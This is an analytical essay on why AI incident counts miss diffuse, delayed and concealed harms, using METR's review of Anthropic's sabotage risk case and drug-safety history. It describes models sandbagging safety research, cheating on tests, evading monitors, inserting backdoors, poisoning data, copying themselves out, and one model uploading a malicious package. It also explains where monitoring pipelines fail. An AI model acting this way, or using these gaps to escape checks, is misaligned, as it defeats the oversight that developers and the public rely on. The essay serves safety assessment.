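Li and colleagues rely heavily on a comparison with social media, which they say identifies mechanisms to investigate but does not prove that repeated AI use is harmful. Their argument could also be misused, because anyone can allege an invisible harm against any product. To address this, they require an assessment to specify an adverse outcome and examine how it relates to AI use. A change in the user is not enough, since good advice changes people too, and some studies have found that AI companions reduce loneliness in the short term.

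Another objection is that long studies could delay useful products. Li and colleagues would ask for more evidence about a persistent personal adviser than about a tool for an isolated task. That seems a sensible way to allocate effort. It also means that the safety case for a personal adviser should include explicit assumptions about months of use.

### Harm that passes through a human decision

Suppose engineers use an AI model to write software, and its training rewarded it for passing tests quickly. When they ask it for a payments program, it leaves out a security check that it can write, because none of the tests look for that check. An engineer reads and approves the code, and eight months later thieves exploit the gap.

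The theft is a distinct event, everyone recognises it as harm, and the company has good reason to report it. But investigators will find a missing check and an engineer who approved the code, and they may well attribute the theft to human error.

They would have trouble even if they knew that the model had written the code, because human programmers leave out security checks too. Suppose that the check is missing from 2 per cent of programs that people write alone and from 3 per cent of those they write with the model. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the share of flawed programs in the second group that would have been sound without the model is:

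(3 − 2) / 3 ≈ 33 per cent

The other two thirds would have been flawed anyway, so for any one theft, the model probably made no difference. An investigator who judged each case separately on the balance of probabilities would clear the model every time, even though it had increased the number of flawed programs by half. The investigator could find the problem only by comparing the two groups.

The same thing can happen with advice. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who becomes more isolated while using an assistant. The assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the user may have turned to the assistant because they were already isolated, or both may be true. In the radiation study, one participant told Ehsan and colleagues, "I've no idea why the AI suggested it, but I accept it anyway." If a plan approved this way turned out to be wrong, the hospital's records would show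 a clinician's decision.

A model may harm someone who never used it. Ifländer and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic systems made users more certain that they were right in a conflict and less willing to resolve it. The other person in the conflict might never learn that an AI was involved. The evidence is mixed, however. In a test with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make users blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

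### Concealed harm

A model might also hide the behaviour that causes the damage. Suppose a developer asks a model to look for weaknesses in the software that will monitor future models. The model finds ten and reports six. Nobody knows how many exist, so six looks like decent work.

This is a threat model, a description of how a harm could come about, not a documented case. Researchers call this kind of deliberate underperformance sandbagging. It would be misalignment, but from the outside it would look like a lack of ability.

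Diffuse, delayed and hard-to-attribute harms escape notice because people look in the wrong place or don't look for long enough. A model that conceals its behaviour may also behave differently when watched, so more tests of the same kind could make the developers more confident without giving them more reason to be. If the model also summarises its own work, the developers depend on it to report its own misconduct.

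The damage could spread to other safety cases. If the developer used the model's incomplete list to argue that its monitoring software was reliable, every safety case that depended on that software would contain a weak step. There would be no accident to investigate, and the evidence would look stronger than it was.

Wei and Heim note that some hazards in AI systems may be discoverable only by outside experts or by red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Sandbagging on safety research is probably one of these hazards, since finding it would take an audit designed for the purpose. Even someone who thinks sandbagging is unlikely should include it in the sorting, because doing so takes almost no effort and makes clear that user reports are very little evidence of whether the model sabotages research.

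### What AI incident databases record

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is one of the largest collections of reports of harm involving AI. Its founders modelled it on aviation's shared records of accidents. Anyone can submit an incident, and editors review it. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports it held in March 2025. Each incident has between one and 58 reports, mainly from the news and trade press. Aviation databases draw on the work of specialist investigation teams, but the AIID relies on press coverage, which often lacks technical detail.

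Journalists prefer some harms to others. According to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, databases built from news reports contain too many acute, dramatic events covered in English and too few chronic, diffuse ones. Even for events that do make the news, a raw count has the same weakness as a count of drug reports, because it mixes three quantities:

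number of reports = exposure × harm per use × chance that a harm is reported

A model could become twice as harmful while the press lost half its interest, and the count would stay the same.

The entries also vary enormously in how many cases they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each describing one case, and 12 for 2025, which together represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases because a few summarised the experience of large groups of users. The number of entries rose sixfold and the estimated number of cases rose at least five-thousandfold, but neither increase measures how much the danger changed.

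In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked the AI Incident Database (AIID) against better data. Companies that test self-driving cars on California's public roads must report every collision to the state within ten days, and must also report the miles their cars drive. The researchers sorted each month into one of six phases, from no recorded incidents through rapid expansion to rare and under control. They did this once with the AIID's entries on self-driving cars and once with the state's collision reports.

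The two sets of labels matched in 15.3 per cent of months. Some matches would occur by luck. If one source labels 20 per cent of months "rapid expansion" and the other labels 30 per cent that way, they will coincide on that label in about 6 per cent of months even if they have nothing to do with each other. Adding up these figures for all six labels gave an expected agreement of 9.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, exceeds the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, as a share of the largest possible excess:

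κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa here was 0.062, so the AIID's entries were almost no help in predicting which phase the state's reports would indicate. The AIID had no incidents in 54 per cent of the months, whereas the companies reported at least one collision every month.

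The paper says the two sets of records overlap for 85 months, but the dates it gives, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The AIID's entries also include Tesla crashes under human supervision and a few incidents outside California, which may explain some of the mismatch with the state's figures. Abraham and colleagues did better when they read the entries instead of counting them. They picked out turning points such as the self-driving taxi company Cruise's arrival on California's roads in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. But they already had the state's figures, and experts without them might not have done as well.

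Collisions are among the easiest harms to count. If a database built from news reports misses most of the pattern in collisions, there is little reason to expect it to reveal a slow increase in bad advice.

### What better reporting could add

The weaknesses of today's databases are also a reason to build a better reporting system. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a government system to collect reports of harm from AI developers and users. Developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, and anyone could report less serious ones. They argue that tests before release cannot anticipate every use of a model, and that most of what companies learn afterwards never reaches regulators. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise calls adverse-event reporting a critical first step towards using data to judge the costs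 and benefits of regulation.

In Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), Gailmard and colleagues support the proposal with the example of social media. Platforms had no duty to monitor or report harms systematically, so policymakers were largely unaware of problems such as damage to users' mental health until they became crises. Gailmard and colleagues expect reports to reveal problems that appear only through repeated use, which would include some diffuse and delayed harms.

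People can also report a problem before it causes harm. Wei and Heim describe a sequence in which a problem can be reported at any stage. It starts with a hazard, a flaw in the system. The hazard becomes a "situation" when the flawed system meets the outside world, and it may then lead to a near miss or to actual harm. Near misses are far more common than disasters. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. An evaluator who discovered that a model flatters its users could report that as a hazard without finding anyone it had harmed.

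This is a good answer to the complaint that reporting works only for accidents. But its value depends on whether someone can observe the flaw, which is easier for some types of harm than for others.

Near-miss reports would probably help most with harm that passes through human decisions. An engineer who notices a missing security check before approving the code can report which model wrote it. One report is weak evidence, but hundreds about the same omission would be a good reason to investigate. Omissions that engineers don't notice would go unreported.

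For diffuse harm, Dai and colleagues propose a system in which people report any experience with a particular AI product that they find problematic. An administrator pools the reports and acts on patterns, so even a complaint too minor to act on alone can count. This would work for a model that irritates its users or keeps making the same small mistake, but less well for a sycophantic one, because people who enjoy being agreed with will not complain about it.

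Delayed harm is even harder to count, because users must notice a change in themselves and then connect it with the product. Li and colleagues want reporting forms that let people describe a whole sequence of conversations without having to identify one offending sentence. That would make reporting easier for users who already suspect a problem.

A reporting system would give researchers who discovered concealed behaviour somewhere to send their findings, but it would not make the discovery for them.

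Companies may also decline to join a reporting scheme. American railways have a confidential scheme modelled on NASA's successful one for aviation, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined it. They expect competition to make AI developers similarly reluctant to share information. A legal duty could overcome that reluctance if the law states clearly what companies must report. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers used vague rules on safety defects to avoid handing over documents.

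These proposals would let people report more kinds of problems, but someone would still have to look for many harms. The table shows where counting fails for each type of harm and what an investigator might observe instead.

| Type of harm | Condition that fails | What might still be seen |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuse | No single instance stands out, and users may not recognise it as harm | The behaviour itself in the model's answers, and small average differences between groups of users |
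| Delayed | Users do not recognise the harm while it builds up, and later cannot trace it to one version of the model | Changes in the same people over months of use |
| Hard to attribute | Investigators cannot trace an individual case to the model | More flaws in work done with the model than in similar work done without it, and mistakes that reviewers catch in time |
| Concealed | Nobody recognises the harm, and the model may control the record of what it did | Unexplained differences between the model's results on safety research and on equally difficult work, and the findings of audits designed to detect concealment |

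## Working out what an absence of incidents proves

In March 2026 METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's safety argument for its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of the model's misaligned actions helping to cause a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". According to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic demonstration of new abilities.

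METR relied partly on the fact that nobody had reported a serious incident during a period of deployment. How much that proves depends on whether anyone would have noticed a problem. Anyone who maintains a safety case will be tempted to rely on the same evidence, because it takes no effort to collect.

### The argument for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* deals with a model that uses its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with the organisation's work or decisions, in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic makes four general claims:

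1. Models trained by its current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals that they pursue consistently across situations.
2. Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The assessment combined simulated scenarios, inspection of the model's internal computations, monitoring of early use and testing by outsiders.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment.
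4. Opus 4.6 has limited ability to reason out of sight or carry out long, complex plans, so it would find ambitious sabotage very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards.

METR accepted three of these claims but was uncertain about the claim that the model would be unable to hide its goals. It doubted the assessment's sensitivity, the chance of finding a problem if there was one. One reason was evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. METR expected models to recognise Anthropic's artificial scenarios as tests, and thought good behaviour in them was not very informative until someone had studied how this recognition affects models' behaviour.

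METR also noted some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. In its own tests, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on a task, compared with five for the previous model, Opus 4.5, though the comparison is rough because METR used different infrastructure and checks for the two models. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10 per cent of runs. Cheating on a test is much less serious than sabotage, but METR thought the model might misbehave in other ways that the assessment had missed, some of them perhaps worse.

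The other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR pointed out that five of the 16 had at first said this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

Weeks of public use provide better evidence about a model's abilities than about whether it has hidden goals. Many people test the limits of a new model and share the results, so any major unknown abilities would probably have been discovered. Far fewer people look for sabotage. Anthropic did not monitor specifically for sabotage by models that outside customers were using, and relied on users and researchers to report it voluntarily.

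### Which kinds of sabotage would leave an event

Anthropic describes eight pathways by which sabotage could contribute to a catastrophe. The middle column of the table gives Anthropic's rating of how much monitoring and related safeguards reduce the risk. The last column shows whether each pathway would meet the conditions for a countable event.

| Pathway | Monitoring, as Anthropic rates it | Would it leave a countable event? |
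|---|---|---|
| Doing deliberately poor work on safety research | Weak | No, because each lapse looks like an ordinary mistake |
| Sabotaging a few important safety experiments | Moderate | Only if someone traces a wrong result to tampering |
| Hiding backdoors in code for later models to use | Moderate | Yes, if someone finds the backdoor |
| Poisoning the training data of future models | Moderate | Probably not until a later model misbehaves, and the cause would then be hard to trace |
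| Copying itself to an outside server and running there | Moderate | Yes, if someone notices the transfer or the copy |
| Running an unmonitored copy of itself inside Anthropic | Weak | Yes, if someone notices the computing power it uses |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Moderate | Sometimes, but the other company might not report it |
| Distorting decisions in major governments | Weak | No, because officials make the decisions |

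Poor safety research, poisoned data and distorted government decisions would leave the least trace, so an absence of incidents is the weakest evidence against these three pathways. Anthropic also relies most on the model's good disposition for these three, rating lack of propensity as a strong safeguard there and only a moderate one elsewhere. METR singled out the arguments about these three as weaker because they rely on the alignment assessment, though it still mostly agreed that each pathway added little risk.

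Poor work on safety research is the clearest example of harm that produces no reportable incident. Anthropic thought that deliberate underperformance by Opus 4.6 was unlikely to more than quadruple the time a particular experiment took, but a much smaller slowdown could still delay important research. Anthropic was not confident it could detect the problem by looking for research areas where the model did unusually badly, because the areas vary so much in difficulty.

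Public use is also the wrong place to observe most of these pathways. Anthropic expects a substantial part of the risk to come from use inside the company, where the model has the most access. The public record is still some evidence, since a model that consistently pursued a dangerous goal would probably show signs of it with customers too. Anthropic makes this argument about its earlier models, which it had deployed so widely that it would have expected to see warning signs. The argument is much weaker for a model that adopts a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of situations, and Anthropic accepts that it cannot fully rule out that possibility.

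### How far a quiet record should move an estimate

Bayes' rule shows how much a quiet record should change the estimated chance that a model has a flaw:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(quiet record | flaw) / P(quiet record | no flaw)

The prior odds are the odds of a flaw before anyone looks at the record, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The fraction compares how likely a quiet record is with the flaw and without it. If a quiet record is equally likely either way, the fraction is 1 and the record does not change the odds.

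Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a certain flaw, which makes the prior odds 1 to 9, or about 0.111. Assume for simplicity that a model without the flaw always has a quiet record. The result then depends on the detection probability, the chance that somebody would have noticed and reported the flaw if it existed. If that is 0.9, a flawed model would have a quiet record only one time in ten:

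posterior odds = 0.111 × 0.1 / 1 ≈ 0.011, a probability of about 1.1 per cent

If the detection probability is 0.02, a flawed model would have a quiet record 98 times in 100:

posterior odds = 0.111 × 0.98 / 1 ≈ 0.109, a probability of about 9.8 per cent

The same weeks without incidents lower the estimated risk by almost nine tenths in one case but barely change it in the other. If two people accept these figures and still disagree about what the record proves, they must disagree about the prior or the detection probability, and finding out which saves time.

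Frequent misbehaviour is easier to detect, because each act gives reviewers another chance. If they catch each act with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance that they catch at least one of *N* acts is:

1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*

Anthropic's figures for its internal monitoring allow a rough estimate of *r*. For more than 90 per cent of its employees, an AI monitor checked at least 10 per cent of the code edits and commands made through the company's coding tool. The monitor recognised 91 per cent of 187 simulated attacks. If both figures held in practice, it would flag about 9 per cent of acts of sabotage. A model that committed one act would probably not be flagged, but one that committed 25 would have about a 91 per cent chance of being flagged at least once.

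A flag is useful only if someone follows it up. The monitor produced about 10,000 flags a week. A second AI model removed common false alarms, a third summarised what was left, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic had not tested the second model's filtering or the process from end to end. As a hypothetical example, if only one in ten genuine flags got through these later steps, the chance of catching a model that acted 25 times would fall from 91 per cent to about 20 per cent. Developers can estimate this rate better by planting known faults and counting how many their reviewers find.

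A second quiet period usually proves less than the first. Suppose the assessor is unsure whether the monitoring works, and gives equal weight to a detection probability of 0.9 and one of 0.02. If the model has the flaw, the chance of a quiet period is then the average of 0.1 and 0.98, which is 0.54, so one quiet period lowers the risk from 10 per cent to 5.7 per cent. A second would lower it to 3.1 per cent if it were independent evidence. But the same monitoring covered both periods, and if a blind spot made it miss the flaw the first time, it would probably miss it again. The risk after two quiet periods is therefore still about 5.1 per cent. The same caution applies to quiet records for successive models if the same people monitored them with the same tools.

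### Whether a deceptive model would leave the same record

Suppose a developer released a deceptive model after mistakenly concluding that it was safe. The published assessment would describe good test results and no worrying incidents, much like an assessment of an honest model. If this evidence were equally likely whether the model was deceptive or honest, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule would be 1, and neither the test results nor the absence of incidents should reassure anybody.

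The developer can answer only by showing that its checks would have caught a deceptive model. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, calls this a reliability claim and says that Anthropic and METR both depend on such claims. It argues that neither capability tests nor auditing games, the usual evidence for these claims, provides strong support. In an auditing game, investigators try to find a flaw that colleagues have deliberately trained into a model. Redwood also notes that Anthropic was only "moderately confident" in its reliability claim for Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model.

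Anthropic had conceded part of the objection in its report on Opus 4.6. A misaligned model might be so wary of being caught that it did nothing harmful, or acted only in ways that stayed unnoticed for many months of public use. Anthropic agreed that good behaviour in deployment would not be sufficient evidence against such a model. But it thought current models were very unlikely to be that cautious without some earlier model failing more clumsily, which would have served as a warning.

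Some evidence suggests that models are clumsy at hiding what they do. In one test, Anthropic told Opus 4.6 to complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on its main task. The model succeeded 18 per cent of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic concluded that a model no better than this at hiding a real goal would almost certainly be caught. METR was less reassured because it expected further training to raise the score. METR's preliminary results also suggested that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring competently when it did not write out its reasoning.

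Later events partly supported the idea that milder failures come first. Anthropic investigated incidents in which Claude models took harmful actions on the real internet during cybersecurity evaluations. In one, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to do harm to finish a task. It had described milder forms of both problems in earlier reports on its models, but this warning did not prevent the incidents. Neither problem is concealment, however, and a model that set out to deceive might not show milder failures first.

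In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It said the evidence could still support a "very low" rating and that the change mainly reflected greater uncertainty.

The argument from earlier models also depends on gradual progress. Anthropic wrote that it could not use this argument to declare all its future models safe in advance, because it requires experience with a similar model that is not dramatically less capable. By April 2026 Anthropic was already describing Mythos Preview as significantly more capable than its earlier models, and users were giving it more autonomy. A lack of incidents with Opus 4.6 is therefore weak evidence that a model with new capabilities is safe.

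### What no cases in a million conversations rules out

Reviewers who read a large sample of conversations and find no misbehaviour can put an upper limit on how often it happens. If each conversation independently has a probability *p* of containing misbehaviour, the chance that *n* conversations contain none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95 per cent limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 0.05:

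(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

If reviewers find no cases in one million conversations, the rate is probably no higher than about three per million, an estimate statisticians call the rule of three. A service that handles a billion conversations a week could still have up to 3,000 cases a week.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every case they read. If they recognise only a fraction *d* of cases, the limit becomes:

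*p* ≈ 3 / (*n* × *d*)

Reviewers who catch one case in ten can rule out only rates above about 30 per million, or 30,000 cases a week. These figures are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. If an assessor reports "no cases in a million conversations" without giving *d*, the share of cases reviewers catch, readers can't work out the upper limit.

The rule also assumes that the sample is random. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic analysed conversations from a pilot with outside users, but only those that users had agreed to share. Sabotage would matter more at a bank or a government department than in a student's work, but the bank or department might be less willing to share its conversations.

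The conversations must also be independent. Suppose the million conversations come from 10,000 companies, and the model misbehaves only with certain companies' software. A thousand clean conversations from one company then provide little more evidence than one would. The sample is effectively closer to 10,000 observations, and the limit is about three companies in every 10,000.

The last assumption is that the model behaves the same way from month to month, and whether or not anyone will review the conversation. If a model waits for a good opportunity to misbehave, the calculation can be correct but misleading about the risk. Suppose a worthwhile chance for sabotage comes up once in ten million conversations and the model always takes it. A random sample of one million would contain no such case about 90 per cent of the time. A billion conversations would contain about 100, far below the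 rule of three's limit of 3,000, but 100 acts chosen for their effect could do more damage than 3,000 random ones.

The limit also applies only to the conditions under which reviewers took the sample. If the developer later lets the model operate more of a customer's systems, opportunities become more common and the old sample no longer applies. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) raised the related possibility that a misaligned model might hide its capabilities while waiting for a better chance to commit sabotage.

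Anthropic tried to test whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave so rarely that testers would never see it, but often enough for it to happen at least once in a larger deployment. For example, a behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in 10,000 test runs, but would appear about 1,000 times in a billion real conversations. Anthropic had little confidence in the test's results because it had not managed to get the model to do its best at the task.

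### Harm hidden in a background rate

The rule of three helps only when a reviewer can recognise an individual case by reading it. With diffuse harm, the only sign may be a slight rise in misfortunes that also happen without the model. Developers may also leave such harm out of their safety arguments, as Anthropic (2025) did when it placed sycophancy outside the scope of its first sabotage report.

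Suppose ten million people use an assistant for advice about money, and 1 per cent of them, or 100,000 people, would lose a large sum in any given year even without it. If the assistant's flattery raises that risk by a relative 2 per cent, to 1.02 per cent, another 2,000 people lose a large sum each year, for a total of 102,000.

If the background rate is known only to within 5 per cent, the expected number without the assistant could be anywhere from 95,000 to 105,000. A total of 102,000 falls inside that range, so the assistant could harm an extra 2,000 people every year and nobody could tell from the total.

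More users would not solve this problem, which comes from the estimate of the background. If the background were known exactly, an extra 2,000 losses would stand out clearly, because chance alone would usually move a total of 100,000 by only a few hundred. With 100 million users there would be 20,000 extra losses, but the uncertainty about the background would also grow tenfold, to 50,000 in either direction. An investigator needs a better estimate of what would have happened to the same people without the assistant.

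### When a quiet record is good evidence

A record without incidents is still strong evidence against crude, frequent or conspicuous misbehaviour, because many people would have had the chance to see it and would have recognised it. Users noticed GPT-4o's exaggerated flattery within days. If another model had weeks of heavy use without similar complaints, an assessor could reasonably conclude that it did not flatter people that blatantly, but could not rule out subtler flattery.

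Past discoveries help to show which problems people notice. Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes wrote code designed to pass particular tests instead of solving the problem. Anthropic observed this in deployment, and its pre-release testing had generally revealed the same sort of problem. An absence of reported cheating of this kind therefore deserves some trust. Anthropic also expected to hear from affected users about a significant fraction of highly consequential incidents, even in places it did not monitor. That expectation is reasonable for a deleted database but much less so for a slightly worse decision, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had made only a modest effort to check how reliably people report bad behaviour.

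An assessor who treats an absence of recorded incidents as evidence of safety should therefore write down, for each harm in the safety case, the probability that it would be detected if it occurred. For poor work on safety research or distorted advice to governments, that probability may be close to zero. The assessor's prior estimate of the risk should then barely change, however many months pass without a recorded incident.

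Assessors who write down the detection probability can also recalculate the risk if the monitoring turns out to be faulty. Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview, though it did not believe they posed significant safety risks at that model's level of ability. Suppose an assessor had used a detection probability of 0.9 to lower a risk estimate from 10 per cent to 1.1 per cent, then learned that a fault had cut the true probability to 0.45. The estimate would rise to about 5.8 per cent. The safety case would lose most of the support it had gained from the absence of incidents, even though nobody had seen the model do anything wrong.

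## Measuring diffuse and delayed harm by comparison

By comparing people who used a product with similar people who did not, an investigator can find a harm that nobody reports, even if nobody recognises an individual case. The rate among non-users shows how often the harm happens without the product. In the example of the assistant whose users lost money, nobody knew that rate precisely enough. The histories of two drugs, rofecoxib and diethylstilbestrol, show what such comparisons can reveal and how people can misread them.

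### Rofecoxib and a common illness

American and European regulators approved rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller sold as Vioxx, in 1999. Its manufacturer withdrew it in September 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then more than 80 million people had taken it (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026, *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*).

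Many people with arthritis have heart attacks, so doctors had little reason to suspect the painkiller rofecoxib when a patient had one. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases*, searched the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects. They found no report of an acute heart attack on rofecoxib before the last quarter of 2003, and the reports did not cross their threshold for a signal until the last quarter of 2004, after the drug had been withdrawn. Of the 2,422 reports they found, 93 per cent concerned heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal but were reported only after the risk became public. Their listed search terms do not include plain "myocardial infarction", so they may have missed some earlier reports.

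Randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance so that the groups are otherwise alike, revealed the problem sooner. In the VIGOR trial, 8,076 patients took either rofecoxib or an older painkiller, naproxen. The trial was mainly meant to compare damage to the stomach and gut, and rofecoxib roughly halved the serious cases. But 0.5 per cent of the rofecoxib patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 per cent of the naproxen patients. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 20 people compared with four. The FDA had these results in June 2000.

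VIGOR had no placebo group, so its result could mean either that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. The trial's researchers suggested that naproxen was protective, as *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* recounts. Five years later, the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the trial, wrote in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that the report contained inaccurate data, which raised doubts about some of its conclusions.

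The APPROVe trial compared rofecoxib with a placebo in 2,586 patients to test whether the drug could prevent growths in the bowel. After three years, 3.6 per cent of those on rofecoxib had suffered a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 2.0 per cent on placebo, according to NEJM Clinician. The increase appeared only after 18 months of treatment, so a one-year trial would probably have missed it.

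Health records might have given an earlier warning. In the records of 30 million Europeans, Patadia and colleagues found that, as early as the third quarter of 2000, people had heart attacks 4.5 times as often while taking rofecoxib as when not taking it. The ratio later settled at about two. But their method did not correct for other differences between users and non-users that could explain the result, such as arthritis, which can itself raise the risk of heart disease.

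Moslemzadeh and colleagues tried to reduce confounding with two other comparisons, using British doctors' records. In the first, they matched 3,218 patients who had suffered a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 similar patients. Everyone in both groups had taken rofecoxib at some time, and the researchers checked whether the ill patients were more likely to have taken it recently. The estimated extra risk for current users was 18 per cent, which could have been detected after three years. In the second, they compared each ill patient's use of the drug just before the illness with the same patient's use in earlier months, which removes the influence of patients' permanent characteristics. The estimated extra risk was 83 per cent, which could have been detected after two years.

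Both comparisons got the direction of the effect right, but 18 and 83 per cent would lead to very different decisions. The 83 per cent figure may be too high because rofecoxib was becoming more popular, which would make a patient's most recent months more likely to include a prescription even if the drug were harmless. AI use has also been growing quickly, so the same bias could affect a study that compares users with their own past.

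### Diethylstilbestrol and a rare tumour

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen that doctors once prescribed to prevent miscarriage. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) gives estimates of 2 million to 4 million for the number of American women who took it during pregnancy. A 1957 advertisement recommended it for "ALL pregnancies". By then, controlled trials had already found no benefit, including one that compared 840 women who took DES with 806 who didn't (Hoover, 2011, *Adverse Health Outcomes in Women Exposed In-Utero to Diethylstilbestrol*). But the trials measured only how the pregnancies went and how the newborns fared, so they could not have revealed what would happen to the daughters as adults.

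Between 1966 and 1969, doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital treated seven young women for clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina. The hospital had never recorded vaginal cancer in a woman under 50. "None of us had heard of it in young people," the gynaecologist Arthur Herbst recalled, according to UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga*.

Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971), in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, added an eighth patient from elsewhere. For each patient they found four healthy women born in the same hospital within five days of her. They interviewed all the mothers about their pregnancies, including any drugs, smoking, bleeding and X-rays. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, and none of the other 32 mothers had.

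Eight cases are enough when the pattern is this clear. Seven of the matched sets contained exactly one daughter whose mother had taken DES. If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, that daughter would be the patient in one set out of five, and the chance that she would be the patient in all seven is:

(1/5)⁷ = 1/78,125

The FDA banned DES in pregnancy the same year.

Other researchers then followed thousands of exposed and unexposed daughters for decades. Exposed women developed the tumour about 39 times as often, but only about one in 1,000 of them ever did. Infertility was far more common, affecting 33.3 per cent of exposed women and 15.5 per cent of the others, though no doctor could have traced one woman's infertility to a pill her mother took while pregnant. For every tumour, DES probably caused well over 100 cases of infertility. Hoover also lists higher rates of breast cancer, premature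 birth and early menopause.

People discovered the tumour despite a delay of 15 years or more because it was so unusual. When a delayed harm is common, as infertility is, doctors have no such clue, and somebody has to plan a comparison to find it. Most of the harm that a flattering or manipulative assistant might do is also common, such as losing money, falling out with friends or making poor decisions.

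The comparison also requires a record of who was exposed. White and colleagues knew only the women's years of birth, so they had to treat everyone born between 1947 and 1971 as possibly exposed, although only a small fraction were. They warn that this could dilute or hide the true risk. A developer that does not record which version of a model each account used will have the same problem.

### Comparisons for AI models

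Developers and researchers have several ways to make such comparisons. The table sets out the main ones.

| Method | What it compares | What it cannot show | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back an update at random | Users of the new version and users of the old one | Harm that both versions do equally | The developer, or a company that builds on the model |
| A trial lasting weeks or months | Volunteers assigned to different assistants, or to none | Rare outcomes, and harm that takes years | Universities, health services or developers |
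| Analysis of real conversations | How often a behaviour occurs in different versions, topics or months | What happened to the user afterwards | The developer, or researchers with access or donated transcripts |
| Pooling users' reports | Complaints per user, by version or type of user | Harm that neither users nor the people around them notice | The developer, a customer or an independent body |

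In a safety case, a developer might use conversation analysis to find out whether a new version flatters people more, and a trial to find out whether that amount of flattery harms them.

### Holding back an update at random

A developer can choose at random which accounts receive an update now and which receive it in six months. Any later difference between the two groups must be due to the update or to chance. Developers already run short tests like this, as OpenAI did before releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but these tests mostly measure whether people like the new version. To detect delayed harm, the developer would have to keep the groups apart for months and measure how the users' lives or decisions changed.

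Small effects require enormous groups. In the earlier example, 1.00 per cent of people lose a large sum each year without the assistant's flattery and 1.02 per cent lose one with it. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of this size, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. With the example's figures:

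*n* = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0101) / 0.0002² ≈ 3.9 million

In groups of that size, about 39,200 people would lose a large sum with the old version and about 39,980 with the new one. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 280 people, so researchers could usually distinguish a difference of nearly 800 from chance. They do not need to know the background rate in advance, because they can measure it over the same months in the group with the old version.

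The required number falls quickly as the effect grows. If flattery raised the risk by 10 per cent instead of 2 per cent, each group would need only about 163,000 people. But if the increase is 2 per cent and only half the people in the new group ever ask about money, the average effect halves and each group must be four times as large, or nearly 16 million.

The largest AI services have enough users for this kind of comparison, but they lack information about outcomes, because a chat log seldom shows whether somebody lost their savings a year later. The developer would have to survey users, many of whom wouldn't reply, or link its records to those of banks or public bodies.

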